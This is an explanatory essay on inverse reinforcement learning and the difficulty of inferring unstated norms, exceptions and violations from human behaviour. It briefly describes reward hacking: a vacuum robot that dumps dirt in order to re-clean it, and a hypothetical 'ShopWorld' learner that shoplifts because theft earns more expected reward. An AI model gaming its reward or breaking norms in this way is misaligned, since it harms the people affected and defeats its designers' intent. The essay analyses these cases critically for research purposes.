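# Inferring unstated norms from inconsistent human behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

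## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what a person values from a record of what they do. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action), and an algorithm searches by trial and error for the behaviour that earns the most reward. IRL reverses this process by starting with the behaviour and inferring the reward function.

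Inferring a reward function from human behaviour is difficult. People follow norms, the standards of conduct that members of a group expect of one another, and many norms have unwritten exceptions. People also misjudge, hurry and give in to temptation. A record of behaviour does not label which of these explains a given action.

### The decision problem and its inverse

Most IRL methods model the observed person with a Markov decision process, by far the most popular model according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). Suppose a woman walking to work reaches a pedestrian light. The *states* are the situations she can be in, described here by whether the light is red or green, whether a car is near, and which kerb she stands on, which makes eight states. Her *actions* are to wait or to step out. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state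 after each action. If she waits, the light may turn green, and if she steps out, she will almost certainly reach the far kerb. The *reward function* gives a number to each action in each state, perhaps a small negative number for every moment of delay and a larger one for stepping out on red. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ². "Markov" means that transitions and rewards depend only on the present state and action, so a norm that depends on something earlier, such as a promise, needs a richer model.

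A *policy* is the full account of what she does: for each state, the probability of each action. To compare actions, one needs their long-run value, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of whatever follows:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the best policy. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of finding a reward function for which observed behaviour is optimal. They characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms. Two assume that the observer knows the entire policy, while the third, more realistic one assumes that the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. The problem is that the set of possible reward functions is large and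 always includes the function that assigns zero reward to everything, since all behaviour is optimal under that function. Ng and Russell therefore used a heuristic that favours the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

### From frequencies to rewards

Optimality is an awkward premise for the woman at the light. If she waits on some mornings and crosses on others, with the light and the traffic just the same, no single best action accounts for her unless the two are exactly tied. Much of the field therefore assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

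P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum is over all the actions a′ available to her. The parameter β sets how closely her choices follow the values of the actions. She chooses at random when β = 0 and takes the best action almost every time when β is large.

Suppose an observer records a hundred mornings on which the light was red and no car was near, and she waited on 80 of them and crossed on 20. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

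β × (Q(wait) − Q(cross)) = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39

With β = 1, waiting is worth 1.39 units more to her than crossing. The 95% interval for this estimate is wide, from about 0.9 to 1.9 with a hundred observations. If the rest of her journey is equally good either way, 1.39 is also the difference in immediate reward. If crossing at once improves the rest of her journey by 0.5, the immediate reward for waiting must be 1.89 higher than for crossing, because waiting is still worth 1.39 more overall after she gives up that 0.5.

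Her inconsistency makes the measurement possible. If she had waited on all hundred mornings, the observer would have learnt that waiting was better, but not how much better. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make the general point in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer can learn only which actions are best from a perfect optimiser's choices, and so can infer very little about the reward behind them.

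*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the exponential rule to whole trajectories. When the outcome of each action is certain, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This distribution matches the average features of the observed routes, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and adds no preference among routes beyond what that match requires.

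Assigning probabilities to whole trajectories rather than to individual actions changes the predictions. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turning, an action-by-action rule gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, whereas the trajectory rule gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues tested the trajectory rule on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, about 13,000 trips before they discarded the short and noisy ones. Given the start and the destination, the route it rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. The figure was 77.3% for the action-by-action rule and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning drivers' preferences, which both rules do.

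Developers of AI systems use the same choice model when they train a reward model on human comparisons. A person picks one of two outputs, and the developers assume that the odds of picking one output over the other grow exponentially with the difference between their scores.

### What unlimited data leave open

Even if the observer has watched the woman long enough to know her policy exactly, and she follows the choice rule perfectly, several reward functions would still fit her behaviour. Irrationality adds another ambiguity, but the ones described below would remain without it.

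Different reward functions can predict the same behaviour. For example, doubling every reward and halving β leaves each product β × Q unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same. Adding the same constant to every reward also makes no difference when the length of the episode is fixed. However, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of work on how people choose routes and activities, cautions that this can change behaviour when the person can end the episode, since extra reward per step gives them a reason to prolong it.

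A second ambiguity, potential shaping, is less obvious and does more damage. Choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward by

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

The agent now receives a bonus on arriving in each state and loses it at the next step. Along any course of action, the bonuses cancel except for a term fixed by the starting state, so they do not change how the actions compare.

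With β = 1 and discounting ignored, two different reward functions both predict that a pedestrian waits at a red light four times in five. The first has a penalty of 1.39 for stepping out on red and no other penalties. The second has no penalty for stepping out, but a penalty of 1.39 for being on the far kerb before the light changes, perhaps because the people who waited are looking at her. Suppose the council then builds a traffic island, so that stepping out on red takes her only halfway. The first function still predicts that she waits four times in five. The second now predicts that she steps out half the time, because doing so no longer puts her on the far kerb early. An observer who has seen only the old crossing cannot tell whether she minds the act or its consequences, and so cannot tell how she will behave at the new one.

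Cao and colleagues showed that, for any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward function yields those values together with the observed policy. Counting the unknowns helps explain why. Eight states with two actions each have sixteen rewards, but a policy supplies only eight independent numbers, one probability per state, which leaves eight degrees of freedom. For a person who follows the exponential rule with a known β, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in the situations that can arise, a result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces to econometric work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

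Behaviour still leaves the reward undetermined in situations that never arise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that in a fixed environment the reward is identifiable only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in cases of probability zero. In theory those cases are few, because someone who chooses by the exponential rule tries every action sooner or later, but a finite record leaves far more cases unobserved. If no ambulance ever came while a pedestrian stood at the kerb, any reward for making way for one is compatible with the data. Exceptions to a rule often concern such rare situations.

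Watching the same person in a second environment removes much of this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, or the same environment under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to an added constant. The reward is the same in both cases, so subtracting one set of equations from the other eliminates it and leaves a linear system in the state values alone. The traffic island provides such a second environment, and observing her there rules out one of the two explanations. More observation at the old crossing would not rule it out. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when one environment does not span all the directions in which rewards can differ, ambiguity persists even with unlimited idealised feedback.

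Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments they come from. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first cycle through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then request demonstrations where they would resolve the most remaining uncertainty about it. In their experiments, this method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. Their main guarantees assume that β is known and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

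Observing behaviour in more environments does not remove all of the ambiguity. The scale of the reward trades off against β in the same way in every environment, so behaviour cannot separate the two, and the reward remains undetermined for situations that arise in none of the environments. Combining environments also assumes that the demonstrator's aims stay the same when the environment changes, which suits robots better than people. A laboratory can change the friction of a table without changing the demonstrator's aims, but a woman who moves to a city where everyone crosses on red may change her norm as well.

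When the observer can't watch the person in any more environments, it must choose among the rewards that still fit her behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose averaging them. The set of fitting rewards is unbounded, so it has to be restricted first. They show that the usual restriction, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others. They bound the long-run values instead, which gives every policy equal weight, and the average then has a simple formula. If the person always acts optimally, the average is 1 for the action she takes in each visited state and 0 for the alternatives. If she follows the maximum-entropy rule, it is the logarithm of the probability with which she takes each action.

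The method takes little computation and requires no arbitrary choices, but it does not recover a motive. For the woman at the light, it assigns ln 0.8 to waiting and ln 0.2 to crossing, a difference of 1.39, which only restates how often she did each. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) discusses the same logarithm as a "trivial estimator" that fits any behaviour perfectly and in general differs from the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations support this point. On a ten-by-ten grid where the arrow keys had been reversed, planning with the averaged reward largely repeated the demonstrated actions. This is a defensible default for an observer with no other information, but it means that whatever the woman did often counts as what she values.

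### Why learn values from behaviour

One reason to accept these difficulties is that writing a reward function by hand is also difficult. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer might give the car +1 whenever it brings its speed closer to that of the traffic, but this leaves out the distance to the car behind. The designer has to add a term for each omission and balance the terms by trial and error. A reward that looks sensible can also produce the wrong behaviour. In a textbook example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot that earns a point for each act of cleaning does best by tipping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Demonstrations spare the designer this work, because people who drive well already balance considerations they would struggle to list.

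Russell also argued for inferring rewards instead of only imitating behaviour because rewards transfer better to new circumstances. A policy copied from a person is tied to the circumstances in which the person acted, and a slight change in them can make it useless. A correct reward function still applies after the change, and a planner can use it to work out what to do. However, this transfer depends on the part of the reward function that behaviour in a single environment does not determine. Ng and Russell also had a scientific use in mind, which was to find out what a natural system is optimising.

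In what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Route choice is a favourable case, however, because the relevant features are mostly on the map and an unusual turning seldom breaks a rule that other people expect the driver to follow.

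For norms, the first argument is even stronger, because a designer cannot copy out a list of exceptions if nobody has written one. But the choice model was not designed to handle exceptions, as the twenty mornings on which the woman crossed on red show. Rawat and Rust point out that the exponential formula can be derived in two ways. In machine learning, it usually comes from adding a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward. In econometrics, it comes from assuming that the person always takes the best action given considerations that she can see and the observer cannot, so her choices only look random from outside. This second derivation treats the hidden considerations as independent from one occasion to the next, so it does not account for a standing exception.

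Some of the twenty crossings may have been exceptions that everyone in her town would accept, perhaps because the street was empty at six in the morning or someone had fallen on the far side. She may have made others because she was late, and been annoyed with herself afterwards. The formula accounts for both kinds of crossing with β. If the observer had recorded the right features, the accepted crossings would form a distinct pattern. But nobody has listed the features of an unstated exception, and it may not follow any simple pattern. Could the observer tell from the record which crossings express her values and which go against them, and if so, how?

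## Exception, error and violation

The exponential choice rule does not distinguish between the times the woman at the light crossed on red. Sorting them requires names for the different ways people depart from a rule, and a shop is a simpler example than a street. Suppose a shop's policy is to refuse returns after thirty days, and a clerk who accepts the policy sometimes takes back late goods anyway.

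A shop clerk who accepts a late return may have misread the date, and might have refused the same return on another day. Variation in choice that no feature of the situation explains is *noise*. She may instead give in to insistent customers at the end of a long shift and regret it later. This is a *bias*, a systematic, predictable departure from what her own values recommend. If she takes back a coat late because the customer is her friend, she commits a *violation*, a departure that people who accept the rule regard as wrong, however common it is. If she takes it back because it arrived with a torn lining, she makes an *exception*, a departure that the same people regard as permitted or required in that case.

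A *conflict between norms* arises when two standards apply and she cannot meet both. For example, she may have promised by phone to take the coat back before she knew that the thirty days had passed, and must now break either the promise or the policy.

Three questions separate most of these cases, with typical answers as follows.

| Departure | Does it vary with a feature of the case? | Would the person endorse it on reflection? | Would others who accept the rule endorse it? |
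|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No | No | No |
| Bias | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Violation | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Exception | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Conflict between norms | Yes, a second norm applies | Usually, with regret | Yes, if they rank the two norms alike |

Bias and violation can overlap, because a biased act departs from the person's own values and a violation departs from the group's rule. The clerk who gives in to an insistent customer does both. If a clerk breaks shop policy because they sincerely value loyalty to friends more, that is a violation without bias.

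An exception to a norm and a conflict between norms look similar, but they differ in whether the person still owes anyone anything afterwards. If a shop clerk takes back a torn coat as an exception to the returns policy, nobody expects an apology. If she has promised a customer a return that the policy forbids, and then keeps to the policy, she owes the customer one. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, give the example of opening a fire hydrant to put out a fire during a drought, when emergency restrictions limit water use. They suggest that the order in which someone acts can show which norm she put first, but an observer can infer this only if he already knows that both norms apply. A reward function doesn't contain that information. It gives granting the return the higher value both when the clerk keeps her promise and when she makes an exception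 for the torn coat. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that artificial agents without explicit norms can represent a choice between actions but not a conflict.

A record of behaviour can show whether departures vary with a feature of the case, if it includes that feature. The other questions concern attitudes, and even when an observer can ask about them, the answers need care because people readily endorse what suited them. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, cite a 1957 paper by Gresham Sykes and David Matza on how delinquents justify themselves, for instance by claiming that nobody was hurt or that the act served some higher priority. The clerk could say both about her friends. Her colleagues' view is a useful check on hers, but it only establishes which norms the group has, and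 those norms may be unjust.

### A hundred late returns

Suppose the clerk handles 100 late returns, refusing 80 and granting 20. The split is the same as the pedestrian's, so an observer who records only that each return was late and fits the Boltzmann model with β = 1 again gets an advantage of ln 4 (about 1.39), this time for refusing.

A system that maximises this reward refuses all 100 returns, which makes 20 errors, one for each return the clerk granted. A system that imitates her frequencies grants each return with probability 0.2, whatever the circumstances. On average it grants 0.2 × 80 = 16 of the returns she refused and refuses 0.8 × 20 = 16 of those she granted, which makes 32 errors. The second system does worse because it copies how often she departed from the policy but doesn't learn when she did so.

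Now suppose that 15 of the grants were for goods that arrived faulty and 5 were for the clerk's friends, while none of the 80 refusals involved either. Once the observer adds both features, the model predicts every case, so the apparent noise was systematic. But the fit doesn't distinguish a legitimate exception for faulty goods from favouritism towards friends, because each feature just has a weight large enough to turn a refusal into a grant.

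The size of the weights doesn't help either. Because the clerk granted every return in both groups, the best-fitting weights are infinite unless analysts apply a correction. A common one adds half a grant and half a refusal to each group. Granting then has an advantage of ln(15.5/0.5) ≈ 3.43 for faulty goods and ln(5.5/0.5) ≈ 2.40 for friends, but the difference reflects only the number of cases and would reverse if the clerk had served fifteen friends and taken back five faulty coats.

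So far the clerk's own decisions have been the standard of success. Her colleagues, who accept the policy and its exception for faulty goods, would grant 15 of the returns and refuse 85. The number of errors depends on which standard applies:

| System | Errors against the clerk's decisions | Errors against her colleagues' standard |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, sees only lateness | 20 | 15 |
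| Imitates frequencies, sees only lateness | 32 on average | 29 on average |
| Maximises reward, also sees faults and friendships | 0 | 5 |
| Maximises reward, also sees faults | 5 | 0 |
| Maximises reward, also sees friendships | 15 | 20 |

The system that perfectly predicts the clerk also repeats her favouritism. The one that meets her colleagues' standard does so because the observer never recorded who her friends were. Without that information, her five grants to friends look like noise among 85 ordinary late returns, and maximising the reward removes them. If the observer had recorded friendships but not faults, the same procedure would have kept the favouritism and removed the exception. The choice of features, rather than the data, therefore determined which departures the system would keep. Formal work on IRL similarly shows that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes.

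### Limits that nobody states

Faulty goods are an easy exception because many shops put it in writing. Arnold and Scheutz collect limits on norms that people understand without being told. A driver need not keep waiting at a red light if the light is stuck or a police officer waves her on. A passenger who offers an elderly person a seat is expected to get up. People asked to stand behind the line on a metro platform are expected to stand on the side away from the track. If a fire alarm goes off in a grocery store, a customer who keeps her place in the queue is being oblivious and would earn no praise for respecting the queue.

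In their view, exceptions like these can be part of the norm itself, so knowing the norm includes knowing them. A competent waiter clears the plates but leaves the one a diner is still eating from. Likewise, a driver who eventually passes the broken light departs only from the short sentence people use to summarise the norm. A learner that starts from that sentence will treat the driver's action as a departure that needs explaining, although competent drivers would not.

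People can also obey the literal wording of an instruction without following the norm behind it. In one of the paper's examples, a moderator asks a man who keeps interrupting to stop talking so that someone else can finish. When the moderator later invites him to comment, he shakes his head with his lips pressed shut. He has broken no rule, but bystanders roll their eyes and perhaps trust him less, which gives a learner much weaker evidence than a fine or a reprimand would. Arnold and Scheutz describe a real case from Pittsburgh in which a delivery robot waiting for a light stopped in the middle of a dropped kerb and kept a person in a wheelchair from getting across the road.

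Adding the right features solved the prediction problem in the shop, but it may not work for norms of this kind. Arnold and Scheutz argue that the situations in which a norm applies may have no single feature in common. Before leaving, customers pay at a counter, a desk, a self-service scanner or a table that the clerk has set up outside the door, and only overlapping resemblances link these situations. The paper argues from examples and reports no experiment, so it shows that unstated limits are plentiful, but not that a learner could never pick them up from enough data. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether teaching a request such as "show her some respect" would take a hundred labelled comparisons, a thousand or more, and do not give an answer.

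### What people do and what they accept

A practice can be common without being accepted, and the standard philosophical account of social norms treats how common a practice is and whether it is accepted as separate matters. If nearly everyone departs from a rule in some situation, that does not by itself show whether the rule has an exception there or is widely violated.

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough members of a group know of and prefer to follow on condition that they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that most others will follow the rule. The normative expectation is that most others think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they do not. Carrying an umbrella in the rain depends on neither expectation, since people would carry one whatever their neighbours did or thought. Counts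 of behaviour are much weaker evidence of what people think one ought to do than of what they do.

American drivers often do things that they expect others to disapprove of. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,699 people who had driven in the past 30 days. About 98% believed that people important to them would disapprove of driving while drowsy, yet 20% had done it in that period. While driving, 38% had read a text or email on a hand-held phone, although large majorities expected disapproval of every kind of distracted driving. About half had driven 15 miles per hour over the limit on a freeway, but the gap between behaviour and expected disapproval was narrower for speeding, which drew the least disapproval of all the unsafe behaviours in the survey. Someone who only watched the traffic would see both speeding and phone use as ordinary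 driving, and could not tell that drivers expect more disapproval for phone use.

The figures are self-reported, so they may understate the misconduct. The disapproval figures measure what drivers expect others to think, which may differ from what others actually think. What people see around them also seems to influence how they drive. Drivers who thought risky driving was common in their neighbourhood were more likely to report speeding, tailgating and using a phone themselves, though drivers who speed may also be more inclined to believe that everyone does.

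A violation can also be the choice that maximises reward, rather than a lapse. Arnold and colleagues describe an imaginary "ShopWorld", in which an agent with $50 is in a shop selling a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent. The agent can pick up the trinket, pay for it or leave. Each moment in the shop reduces its reward by 0.1, and getting caught leaving without paying reduces it by 100. Buying the trinket yields about 60 − 30 = 30. Stealing it yields about 60 − 100p on average, where p is the chance of getting caught, so theft yields more whenever p is below about 0.3. With p = 0.1, theft yields about 50 on average, so a reinforcement learner will learn to shoplift, and an IRL system that learns from its behaviour will too. Arnold and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't report testing it.

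The IRL system in ShopWorld may be right about the agent. The theft is neither noise nor bias, because stealing gives the agent a higher expected reward than paying. The error comes when a designer treats the agent's rewards as a standard of conduct. Observing a second environment, which ruled out one explanation of the pedestrian's behaviour, helps less here. With p = 0.1, the agent pays for any trinket that costs less than about $10, so it looks honest at those prices. Watching it at many prices would show that it treats the risk of punishment as a cost of about $10. The observer could then predict every theft but would still have no evidence that stealing is wrong.

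Taylor Olson, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that a system that learns norms purely from what people do or say will behave ethically only if its inputs happen to be ethical. Olson proposes "moral guard rails", basic norms that the system holds independently of such evidence. These would deal with shoplifting, where there is little dispute about what the guard rail should be, but rolling stops are harder.

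A driver makes a rolling stop by slowing at a stop sign, seeing that the way is clear and carrying on without halting. In October 2020 Tesla released software that let some of its cars do this while driving themselves, at up to 5.6 miles per hour, at all-way stops, which are junctions where every road has a stop sign. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla designed this function with seven conditions. The owner had to have switched it on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop below that speed. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, have sufficient visibility, and be at a junction where no road had a speed limit above 30 miles per hour. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

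Tesla in effect wrote down an exception that many drivers make without stating it when it programmed cars to roll through stop signs. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, the company recalled 53,822 vehicles to disable the function, though it knew of no collisions caused by it. In its recall letter, NHTSA (2022) treated failing to stop at a stop sign as a safety risk in itself.

The rolling stop passes two of the tests for an exception. It varies with a feature of the case, since drivers stop fully far more often when another car is crossing, and many drivers would probably defend it on reflection. Another test is whether others who accept the rule endorse the behaviour. Plenty of motorists would, but the regulator does not. The rolling stop may therefore be an exception if the group is drivers, but it is a common violation if the group includes the people who enforce the rule.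 More driving data would not settle which group should count.

The same question came up again in August 2023, when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated a later system, version 12, which the company had trained on video of human driving instead of programming with explicit rules. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that at one junction the car slowed for a stop sign but crossed the line without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, cited Tesla's own data and said that only 0.5% of people stop fully at stop signs. Roadside counts elsewhere have found full stops to be more common. One drive cannot show that the car learned this behaviour from the videos, but if Elluswamy was even roughly right, the videos contained very few full stops. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because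 regulators insisted.

At an earlier stage of the project, human labellers graded the clips and Tesla trained only on those where the driver had handled the situation well, according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk quoted by Greenspun (2023). Musk told the labellers to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". This is a sensible way to remove bad driving, and it selects behaviour by the graders' standard rather than by how common it is. But a passenger may well give five stars to a driver who rolls through an empty junction, so removing the rolling stops took a separate judgement from the regulators.

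### A finite record fits many rules

Even if the clerk's record contained no violations or mistakes, only decisions that her colleagues endorse, it would still fit more than one rule. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke developed it into an explicit argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982).

Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. All her past answers fit both functions, and if she meant quus she should now answer 5. The argument runs as follows:

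1. A person has applied any given rule only a finite number of times.
2. For any finite set of applications, there are many rules that agree with all of them and disagree about some new case.
3. So her past applications do not settle which rule she was following.
4. Nothing else about her settles it. Any instructions she gave herself are more words, which can also bear several readings. Her dispositions, meaning the answers she would give to new questions, are finite too, and they include dispositions to make mistakes, so they show what she would say and not what she ought to say.
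5. Therefore no fact about her makes it true that she was following one of these rules and not another.

Many philosophers reject the conclusion, usually by disputing the claim that nothing else about her could settle the matter. Even if that claim is false, an observer who infers norms from behaviour still has a problem, because past applications leave the rule open. If the shop records ten yes-or-no features of each return, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of return. A hundred returns cover at most a hundred kinds, which leaves at least 924 where a rule could require either a grant or a refusal. At least 2⁹²⁴ rules, roughly 10²⁷⁸, therefore fit everything the clerk has done.

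Nearly all of these rules are absurd, but some are reasonable. "Refuse late returns unless the goods arrived faulty" and "refuse late returns unless the shop was to blame" give the same result for all fifteen faulty items, assuming the shop was to blame for each fault. They give different results when an item with no fault is returned late because the shop's courier lost the parcel for a month. A sensible clerk could hold either rule and may never have considered which.

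Statistical learning theory guarantees that a rule that fits a large record will seldom disagree with the clerk, provided that future returns resemble past ones and the system chooses the rule from a limited enough family. But the guarantee concerns the average case, and exceptions tend to arise in rare ones. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a distracted pedestrian in the path of a truck, whom a bystander ought to push out of the way. A learner whose data contain examples of people not pushing one another, but none of this situation, has no basis for pushing.

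The more common reply is that people learn rules from a handful of examples and mostly agree about new cases, because they share dispositions. Wittgenstein himself emphasised shared training and shared ways of reacting. On Kripke's reading, to say that someone means addition by "plus" is to accept her as a member of a community whose answers hers match. The statistical form of the reply is that learners share a prior, a distribution of confidence over possible rules before any evidence arrives. If rules R₁ and R₂ both predict the record perfectly, Bayes' theorem gives

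P(R₁ | record) / P(R₂ | record) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

A learner who starts out thinking addition is a million times more likely than quus, a rule that gives the same answers for small numbers, will still think so after any number of small sums. When two rules agree on the whole record, the evidence has no effect on the choice between them, so the choice depends on the prior. This explains how people can settle on addition even though the sums they have seen also fit quus.

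Someone has to supply a machine's prior. A general preference for simple rules would eliminate quus, but it would not separate faulty goods from friendship, because "grant returns to friends" and "grant returns of faulty goods" are equally simple, each depending on a single feature. The prior would also have to specify which kinds of reason excuse a departure from a rule. Experiments would have to establish whether people's judgements about breaking rules follow a pattern regular enough to copy. People do not seem to be born with the whole prior. Arnold and Scheutz cite research in which children paid more attention to the spirit of a rule, and less to its letter, as they grew older.

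Kripke's objection to dispositions would still apply even if the prior were one that people really share. Shared dispositions explain why people continue a practice in the same way, but they do not show that the practice is right. If every clerk in a town favours friends, a newcomer with the local dispositions would extend the favouritism to new cases as readily as the exception for faulty goods. Asking the clerks what they expect of one another might show that the favouritism is a violation rather than an exception, if they would be embarrassed for customers to find out. If they would defend it openly, it counts as an exception among clerks, and only the customers would call it a violation.

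## Choices that look inconsistent because of a norm

The clerk's decisions depended on facts about the goods and the customer, which a shop could record. Other norms depend on what else a person could have chosen. Someone who follows such a norm can seem to contradict herself by picking one option over another on Monday and doing the reverse on Tuesday, when only the availability of a third option has changed. Economists studied this problem long before anyone tried to infer rewards by machine, because their theory of choice also infers what people want from their behaviour.

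### Revealed preference

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on observed choices instead of unobservable feelings of satisfaction. If a shopper buys tea when she could have had coffee, she reveals that she prefers tea. Economists call this approach *revealed preference*. It works only if her choices fit together, and two conditions state what that requires of someone who picks exactly one option from each menu:

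- *Contraction consistency*: if she picks an option from a large menu, she also picks it from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- The *weak axiom of revealed preference*: if she picks x from some menu that contains y, she never picks y from a menu that contains x.

If an observer has seen her choose from every pair and every triple, the two conditions are equivalent, and either one guarantees that a single ranking explains all her choices. Her choices from pairs give the ranking unless they form a cycle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. She must pick something when all three are on offer, and contraction consistency requires her to pick the same drink from both pairs that contain it. In a cycle she rejects each drink in one of its pairs, so a cycle would violate contraction consistency.

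The observer can ask about every pair of drinks on a short list, but not about every pair in a continuous range of options. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) show in *Preference Identification* that consistent answers are then not enough to identify the subject's preference. In their example, a subject always prefers the larger of two numbers. After any finite series of questions about numbers strictly between 0 and 1, some preference that ranks 0 above 1 still fits every answer. They solve this by adding an assumption that doesn't come from the data, such as that more is never worse.

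### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that outside premises are needed even to say whether choices are consistent. His best-known example is a guest at a dinner table. When one apple remains in the fruit basket, she politely takes nothing. When two remain, she takes one. Write x for taking nothing, y for the first apple and z for the second. Her choices are then

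C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}

Her choices violate contraction consistency because she picks y from the larger menu but x from the smaller one, which still contains y. They also violate the weak axiom, since she picks y when x is available and x when y is available.

She is being rational, because both times she wants an apple only if taking it doesn't deprive anyone else of the last one. A second apple makes it decent to take the first. Her choices follow one steady policy, but they look contradictory to an observer who knows only the menus and what she chose. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something external to them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

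Another of Sen's examples has the same formal pattern but a different explanation. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. With x for tea, y for staying at home and z for cocaine, his choices match the guest's. But he has learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine, and may not be following a rule about menus. Marketing researchers have found the pattern in shoppers too. Some switch to an expensive product when a shop adds a slightly worse one at the same price, which looks more like a bias. Courtesy, information and bias can all produce this reversal, so the reversal alone is not enough to identify a norm.

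### What the Boltzmann model learns from the guest

Suppose an observer watches the guest at fifty dinners with one apple left and fifty with two, and she behaves as Sen describes every time. The observer fits the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a reward of 0 for taking nothing and a reward of r for an apple. Write w for exp(r). The model gives her a probability of 1/(1 + w) of leaving the last apple. It treats two apples as two separate options, so the probability that she takes one of them is 2w/(1 + 2w). The probability of what she did at one dinner of each kind is therefore

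L(w) = 1/(1 + w) × 2w/(1 + 2w)

This is largest when 2w² = 1, so exp(r) = 1/√2 and r is about −0.35. In the best fit, the guest mildly dislikes apples. The model predicts that she takes the last apple 0.707/1.707 ≈ 41% of the time and takes nothing 41% of the time when there are two apples, but she never does either. It gives each pair of dinners a probability of 0.343, barely better than the 0.333 for a guest who picks among the options at random. Changing β would only rescale r.

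The failure comes from the choice rule, Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this rule obeys *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. But the guest's odds of taking a particular apple over taking nothing change completely when a second apple appears.

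Adding a feature for taking the last apple fixes the fit. If an apple is worth 4 and taking the last one carries a penalty of 8, the model predicts that she leaves the last apple 98% of the time and takes an apple 99% of the time when there are two. Scaling up both values brings both predictions arbitrarily close to 100%.

But the observer had to know to include "last one" as a feature. The two menus in the record differ in many features, including the number of apples, pieces of fruit and options. These features lead to different predictions for a basket with one apple and one pear. If the norm concerns the last apple, she leaves the apple, but if it concerns the last piece of fruit, she may take it. Observing more dinners could help distinguish between the candidate features, but only those that somebody had thought of. The norm may also depend on something outside the basket, since a guest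 may take the last apple when her host urges her to finish the fruit. An engineer familiar with such dinners would add "last one" almost without thinking, and would thereby supply the norm that the system was supposed to learn.

### Writing the norm into the theory

Economists have tried to state the guest's rule exactly. Baigent and Gaertner (1996), in *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest*, characterise someone who takes the second-largest item when one item is larger than all the others, and otherwise takes one of the largest. The same rule reproduces the apple case if the items are ranked by the guest's preference instead of by size. When there is only one apple, it is her single best option, so she takes the next best, which is nothing. Two identical apples tie for best, so she may take either.

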